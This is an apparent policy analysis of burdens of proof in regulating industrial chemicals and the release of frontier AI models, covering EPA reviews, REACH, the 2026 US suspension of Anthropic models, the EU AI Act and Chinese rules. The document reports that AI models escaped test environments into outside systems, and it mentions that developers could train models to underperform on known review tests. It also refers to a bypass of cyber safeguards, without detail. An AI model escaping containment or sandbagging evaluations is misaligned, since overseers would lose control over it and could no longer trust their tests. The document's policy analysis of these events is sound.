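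Manufacturers say the delays hurt them. For GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), auditors interviewed 19 companies that had filed notices, and 16 reported delays. Ten described financial effects, and six said slow reviews gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. According to Manufacturing Dive, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, told Congress that 70% of the members it surveyed had chosen to launch products outside the United States because of problems with EPA's reviews. A lobby's survey of its own members is weak evidence of how common this is, though the auditors' interviews lend it some support.

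Companies cause some of the delay. EPA told GAO that it commonly had to redo risk assessments because companies submitted information late, which could add months to a review.

Requiring a finding does not always make reviews slow. The same law also requires companies to notify EPA before they make new engineered microbes for industrial use, with the same 90-day limit. Between 2017 and May 2022, EPA finished 65% to 97% of each year's microbe reviews on time, and it allowed 132 of the 133 microbes without restrictions. However, EPA reviews far fewer microbes than chemicals, and the microbes may raise fewer doubts.

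The backlog of chemicals remains large. In May 2025, EPA said that more than 504 were past their deadline. The American Chemistry Council's tracker lists 453 cases under review, 416 of them late.

### What counts as "not likely"

GAO's 2023 report also shows how EPA decided the cases it completed. The table adds requests for exemptions from full review, which companies can seek for chemicals they will make in small amounts or that will cause little exposure.

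| Year | New chemicals decided | Allowed without restrictions | Exemption requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 12% | 60 of 362 |
| 2018 | 207 | 27% | 1 of 273 |
| 2019 | 292 | 82% | 1 of 258 |
| 2020 | 237 | 55% | 2 of 204 |
| 2021 | 85 | 42% | 64 of 216 |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 20 | 20% | 65 of 122 |

EPA's reading of the statute changed in these years, although the statute itself did not. The agency must consider uses it can reasonably foresee as well as those the company plans. At first, EPA generally issued an order if any foreseeable use raised concerns. During President Trump's first term, it began to find chemicals "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk based on their planned uses, and to deal with other uses through separate rules that require a new notice. It also tended to assume that workers would wear protective equipment. In March 2021, two months after President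 Biden took office, EPA announced that it would end both practices.

The wording of the law leaves room for either approach. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told the Senate on behalf of an industry coalition that the line between "not likely to present" and "may present" was unclear, as was how certain EPA had to be. A chemical with a 20% chance of posing an unreasonable risk arguably fits both phrases. The company can sell it freely if "not likely" means a chance below 50%, but EPA has to issue an order if it means below 5%. By the threshold formula, a 50% cutoff implies that a wrongful approval is as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a 5% cutoff implies that it is 19 times as bad. EPA officials could therefore change that ratio without Congress amending the law.

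EPA's decisions on exemptions shifted in the same way. It denied 4 of 735 requests from 2018 to 2020, and 129 of 338 from January 2021 to May 2022. Long after 2016, a company requesting an exemption could still start production if EPA did not object within 30 days. New EPA regulations ended this 30-day default in January 2025 and barred the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS from these exemptions.

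### How much of the change came from the law

By 2005 EPA had issued orders on about 4% of the new chemicals whose makers had not withdrawn their notices. From 2017 to May 2022 the figure was 57%, but the rate varied widely within that period, so the average depends heavily on who was running the agency. Even in 2019, the most lenient year, EPA issued orders on 18% of new chemicals, more than four times the earlier rate. The 2016 law therefore probably made restrictions more common under both lenient and strict leadership.

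The mix of chemicals submitted may also have changed. In 2005 GAO estimated that more than 700 new chemicals entered commerce each year. EPA received about 310 notices a year between June 2016 and November 2024, and only 192 in fiscal year 2024. If higher fees and long waits discouraged companies from submitting simple, low-value chemicals, EPA would issue orders on a larger share of the chemicals it did receive, even if it judged each one as before.

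Between 2017 and May 2022, EPA decided on 1,163 chemicals and banned none of them. It kept 13 off the market until their makers had tested them, and it allowed all the others, with or without conditions. (Companies withdrew several hundred more notices before EPA decided on them.) The stricter default therefore worked mainly through conditions and delay. Nobody has good figures on how many people the conditions protected, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the benefits outweighed the delays.

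The effect of the silence rule is easier to identify. EPA lacked the staff to examine every new chemical closely under either law. Before 2016 that shortage let chemicals onto the market with little scrutiny, and since then it has delayed their entry, including that of some chemicals that would replace more dangerous ones.

### "No data, no market" in Europe

REACH, the chemicals law the European Union adopted in 2006, has a rule called "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties. At ten tonnes or more, the company must also assess the substance's safety. The rule covers both new chemicals and those that were already on sale, which companies had until 2018 to finish registering. Companies have now registered more than 20,000 substances.

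The EU's chemicals agency registers a chemical without approving it. The agency checks that the file is complete, and the company can start making the chemical if the agency raises no objection within three weeks. The agency checks only some files in detail, though in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share from 5% to 20%. To restrict a registered chemical, the authorities generally have to show that its risk is unacceptable. REACH therefore gives companies the burden of production for both old and new chemicals, but leaves most of the burden of persuasion with the authorities. In the United States, a company still does not have to test a new chemical before it files a notice, but it cannot sell the chemical until EPA has made a finding.

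### The bills of 2026

In January 2026 House Republicans proposed changing the standard of proof. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would require EPA to find it "more likely than not" that an unreasonable risk will occur. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the draft would also limit reviews to the uses the company names. A chemical would still stay off the market until EPA made a decision, but most of the burden of persuasion would move to the agency. A chemical with a 40% chance of posing an unreasonable risk would need an order today but might not need one under the draft.

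AFPM, a trade group for refiners and petrochemical makers, wants Congress to stop the EPA's missed review deadlines from holding up new chemicals. That would bring back something close to the 1976 rule, which let a company start making a new chemical if the EPA did not act in time.

In February, Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, followed with a Senate draft. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* describes the draft as generally intended to make reviews of new chemicals more efficient. It would also extend EPA's power to charge fees for another 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put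 Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire at the end of September, which gave Congress a reason to act on the wider bills. But a stopgap spending law extended that power on 2 September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats, who were sceptical of the Republican proposals (Borst, 2026, *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*), then won both chambers in November's elections (Aidala, 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will need Democratic votes to revive it.

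## The US government's review of model releases in 2026

Congress has set a default by law for new drugs, reactors, pesticides and industrial chemicals, but not for frontier AI models. In 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department set policy themselves. In May a senior official talked about approving models the way drugs are approved. In June the President signed a voluntary scheme, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. By August the government had secret review rules.

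### From Mythos to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks without human help. The company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic then gave access to about 40 more software companies, in consultation with US security agencies.

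Foreign governments and companies then asked for access. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it before any order had given officials the job of approving a frontier model's users. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released a public version.

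On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order on future models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting them released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Such a rule would create a presumption of denial and place the burden of persuasion on the developer.

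The White House's draft order was much weaker. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) explains that the draft invited developers to give the government 90 days' access before launch and disclaimed any licensing requirement. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

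Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the access period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not provide for any decision when the 30 days end. A developer can release its model even if it skipped the review or the government's testers found the model alarming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to join or the review was too short to find the risks.

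Still, law firm Skadden's note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

The disclaimer also protects developers less than it appears to. As printed in the Federal Register, it covers only the section that sets up the review. A later clause preserves all the legal powers agencies already have, and another states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could not rely on the disclaimer if an agency used a different power.

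### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. A Reuters report carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a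 person close to the company who went further, saying that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

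Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or making them available to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

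The letter was an "is informed" letter, a tool Commerce had earlier used for chips. Its legal basis was doubtful. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country.

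In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal theory plausible on its face but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided.

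### Two accounts of the bypass

The government gave two reasons for acting. Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to Anthropic, officials talked about the bypass in conversation. The two reasons fit together if the safeguards were the main thing keeping hostile users from Mythos-level abilities, but the letter did not specify which military uses worried officials.

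Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass the safeguards and make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed that kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models.

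Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including one of its own small models and a Chinese model, could do the same. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, before and after Anthropic improved them. If that is accurate, it fits poorly with Kessler's account.

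Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response went far beyond what the report supported. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter backing the company.

These comparisons are good evidence that the bypass did little harm by itself, but weaker evidence that nobody could find a worse one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a bypass can get some of those requests through without reaching anything dangerous. No tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

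This evidence would probably not have been enough for an authority to prove danger, and it might not have been enough for a developer to prove safety either. The letter put the burden of proof on Anthropic but did not specify what the company had to prove or to what standard.

### Would the standard have stopped every release?

Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in use has narrow bypasses. Many security experts agree with that premise. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around. That demand sets the acceptable chance of harm in the threshold formula at zero.

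But the government did not propose to apply the standard to every model. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass that level. Under this narrower rule, most releases in June could have continued. Anthropic therefore overstated the immediate effect, but its argument becomes more accurate as other developers reach the same level.

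A standard that depends on capability is also easier to defend than Anthropic acknowledged, because the same flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. However, the official's rule does not settle how much weight to give a bypass that exposes only capabilities weaker models already offer.

The Commerce Department acted far more readily than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had at Davis-Besse. Within about a day of Jassy's call, it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. Export law exempted the department from the usual rules on burden of proof and court review. Kessler told Congress that the letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed sign-off from other departments.

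### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he found that suitable safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after more than two weeks.

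A second letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to. According to DW, the company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the attempts. The government eventually accepted a model that still had a narrow bypass, which suggests that its actual standard, which it has never stated, was lower than the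 one Anthropic had criticized.

The new filter also stops more harmless coding requests. Some of the burden of caution therefore shifted from a single release decision to many small refusals that affect ordinary programmers.

The arrangement resembles a conditional approval. In its statement, the company offered government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises mostly concern future models, whereas the accelerated approval of a drug requires a trial of that drug.

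Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this would give officials a better basis for acting than an undefined fear of misuse. But the companies drafting it would be subject to it, and the bypass that Amazon found would score low on the first criterion. A regulator that adopted the scale unchanged would let these companies help set the standard they have to meet, as with Bayer and the restrictions on dicamba.

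### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The company said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default but considered the preview the best route to wider release, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

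The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order provides for government access to a model before trusted partners get it and for help in choosing those partners, but it gives officials no role in deciding when the public can have it. Within six weeks of the order, the government had gone beyond voluntary review before the preview and was deciding when the model could launch broadly.

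OpenAI waited without being ordered to. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the company did so because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about motive, but a reasonable one.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than ten companies sent representatives to read it the next day. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House what standards it used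 to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

By September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the document published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) pointed out that large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. The White House still had not released it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the document covers.

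A government has some reason to keep the test itself secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because publishing who decides, how long they have and what happens if they find a problem would not help anyone cheat. Judging by Henry and Ottaviani's model of approval, developers also have more reason to keep testing if they know in advance what result will be good enough.

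The White House's vetting plan would reportedly exempt open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three people familiar with the policy and note that these models did not yet match the best American closed ones. American officials also cannot make Chinese developers submit to a review. An exemption might therefore weaken the review little at first.

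But the case for review before release is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. The government's fallback power is also weak for these models, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. An exemption for all open models would still apply if one reached the level of Mythos, a problem that exempting only models below a set level of capability would avoid. Nextgov reported at the end of June that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of the major American developers' models. The exemption for open models may be temporary, since officials reportedly told companies only that they would not test them for now.

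### Is this licensing?

The regime looks very different on paper and in practice.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Practice, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | Developers need not prove anything | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce before its models could return |
| Standard | A classified threshold for which models count, and none for release | Unpublished |
| Silence | The developer may release | No protection, if officials had indeed raised no objection to Fable 5 |
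| Who pays | Agencies, from existing budgets | Agencies, with staff and computing power promised by Anthropic |
| Exceptions | Models below the threshold for cyber abilities | Reportedly, all open-weight models |
| Who decides on withdrawal | Not covered | The Commerce secretary, by letter |

One person familiar with the events told Axios on 13 June that this was already "a de-facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress agrees, as does Londoño (2026) in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Both think the current arrangement gives the President too much discretion. Londoño opposes approval before release, while the Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

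The government used the defining power of a licensing authority, the power to refuse, on Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route. Because he gave this warning in public, the bureau does not need to send many letters.

On the other side, the government compelled only one company, and no court has confirmed that it had the power to do so. A developer does not have to apply for anything, and it could in principle decline a request like the one OpenAI accepted and fight any letter that followed. But officials decided in June and July when the public could have access to the most capable closed models of two companies, which was licensing in effect. It is harder to say whether this has lasted, because unless the White House publishes the framework, outsiders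 cannot tell whether officials have held later models, such as Opus 5.5, GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, to the same test, or to any.

Londoño also claims that the arrangement may be worse than a formal "FDA for AI". This is unconvincing on delay alone, since OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch, while the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary drug is ten months. His case is much stronger on whether a company can count on keeping its product on the market. A company can sell an approved drug until the FDA finds statutory grounds to withdraw approval, and the company can demand a hearing. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government, apparently without objection, but lost the right to offer it to foreigners three days after launch.

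Without a standard, it is also impossible to tell whether Commerce acted for safety or political reasons. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court in June. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export letter. None of this proves that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. But if Commerce had measured Fable 5 against a published test, anyone could have checked whether a model from a company on better terms with the government would also have failed.

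### Commercial pressure in both directions

Business interests pushed the government to be more lenient. In May, three men with large stakes in technology companies helped stop an order that would not have required anything of them. Business interests also influenced the cut from 90 days to 30, and perhaps the exemption for open models, which Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had defended against early restrictions. After the shutdown, security companies also pushed for leniency because they wanted Anthropic's models back.

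In June, however, companies also pressed the government to restrict a model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, so Jassy was probably not just trying to hurt a rival. He also told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models. The other callers remain unnamed, so outsiders can't judge their motives. If the government acts on private calls, companies can use them to hurt a competitor, because a letter to one company leaves the others free to sell. The FDA also hears complaints from rival firms, but it has to justify a withdrawal with evidence that the accused company can see and answer.

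Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public also gave the government leverage. The company had recently raised funds at a valuation of $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with Washington could threaten the share sale, as could the risk that officials might switch its models off again. A company in that position loses more from each day of delay than from almost any promise that would end the delay. That may help explain why Anthropic, which had called the directive a misunderstanding on 12 June, was offering the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power by the end of the month.

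## AI release rules in the European Union, China and American states

The Commerce Department used powers that Congress wrote for controlling exports to stop Anthropic's models. The European Union, China, California and New York have laws written specifically for AI. In the European Union and the two states, a developer can release a frontier model without government approval. China's rules call for a filing, but in practice a developer cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until officials accept the filing.

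| Law | Permission before release | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | The Commission, when it wants to fine a company or restrict a model | The developer may release |
| China's rules on generative AI | Required in practice for public services | The company | The service stays closed to the public |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | The state | The developer may release |
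| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | The state | The developer may release |

### The European presumption

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could affect health, safety or society on a large scale. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and it can change the threshold.

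A provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can attach arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* states that the provider must demonstrate this and that poorly supported arguments fail. The provider therefore bears both burdens on whether the strict duties apply to a model above the threshold, while the Commission must make the case for applying them to a model below it.

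Article 52 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider that argues its model does not pose systemic risk. Since a model falls into the systemic-risk category as soon as it meets the condition for it, a provider that hears nothing probably has to carry out the duties anyway. But the provider can still release its model even if the Commission rejects its argument, because the European presumption only determines which duties apply. The American pesticide presumption, by comparison, could cause a product to lose its place on the market.

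The experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, or at least to give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. Otherwise officials could spend much of their time on models far from the frontier.

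### What a provider must do before release

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not specify methods. A provider can follow the voluntary Code of Practice or show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

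The Code sets more specific requirements for companies that sign it. A signatory must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Before release, it must also identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also gives a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

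ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that whether a signatory goes ahead depends on its own finding that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that cannot tell whether they are acceptable should therefore not release, so the Code creates something close to a presumption of denial inside the company. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, runs the assessment and judges the result. It must justify its criteria to the AI Office, which can object, but it does not have to wait for the Office to agree.

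The Code also calls for independent outside testing, except when a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. This exception resembles the predicate rule for medical devices and could have the same weakness. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

Companies opposed parts of these rules. A submission on a draft of the Code, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, asked the drafters to delete two measures that would make providers prove their compliance in advance, "reversing the burden of proof". That passage was apparently about copyright, but the submission also called many of the systemic-risk commitments overly prescriptive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked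 for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused to delay the rules on general-purpose models, which took effect that August. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act.

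### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The standards for these steps are uneven. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures against a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a harsher measure, but the article does not specify how strong. In theory, the Commission could have to prove less to request a model's withdrawal than to request a better filter.

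A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to share their preliminary findings and hear the company before they fine it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the amount. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received Lutnick's letter in June. A company takes in 3% of its annual turnover in about 11 days, so a developer that expected to lose months of sales by complying might prefer to pay the fine, though it would risk further fines.

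The Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and treats its formal powers as a fallback, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Limited staff may be one reason. The Code's drafters endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but according to Soares it had 38 in July 2026. The US government also objects to European enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

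### The research exemption

The first serious test of release rules involves models that did damage before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

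Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

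On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a strong legal defence. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research and development before release.

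The Commission can answer that providers must assess risks from "the development" of a model, and that the duty to notify often begins before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the companies had meant to keep the tests away from outside systems, so the exception for real-world testing fits an escape poorly.

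Under one reading, which reconciles most of these provisions, a provider that releases a model would have to show that it had assessed the risks of developing it, but would have no duty under the Act for a model it never released. The Commission's case would then depend on which models escaped and whether the companies ever sold them in Europe. The exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it would help a company much less if the model it was testing was already on the market.

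Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reads the AI Act more broadly and argues that it can apply once a company uses an AI system internally, even if no customer ever does. That would cover a model writing code for its developer, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model still in a test environment. If the companies' narrower reading prevails, a developer could run a dangerous model in its own laboratory with few duties under the Act, however strict the rules on release became.

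### China: a filing that works as permission

China's system began with a filing requirement, which was much lighter than a licence. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days *after* starting the service. The regulator then had 30 working days to register a complete filing.

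In August 2023 China extended this to generative AI. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people now need a security assessment as well as a filing. Officials apply that description to almost any chatbot open to the public, and they expect the company to finish the process before launch. Baidu kept its chatbot, Ernie Bot, largely behind a waiting list from March 2023 until 31 August, when regulators cleared it and several competitors.

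The company first tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then run their own tests and pass the file to the national office. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the process could take months and that officials asked the models batches of questions, many about politics. A company that builds on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

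A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Unusually for a safety test, the standard also counts excessive caution as a failure, so the model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer.

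A pass mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. This may be enough for a regulator that wants to control what most users read, but it is a poor test for rare and catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 1,000 answers would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. It does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. A company that gets no response must keep waiting, because the rules do not treat a lack of response as approval. Officials who doubt a model can ask for more tests.

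Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how Chinese regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them. The practice became stricter while the written rules still described it as filing. Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, was arguing against a similar review in the United States and had reason to stress the danger. But the warning, published in May 2026, held up well. By the end of June, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request under a scheme that was voluntary on paper. Loesel preferred voluntary testing by CAISI, but that was already available and did not prevent this.

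The Chinese rules leave out much of what worries Western governments about frontier models. They do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. They regulate services, so publishing a model's weights does not in itself seem to require registration. The tests deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

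### California: from a ban to disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

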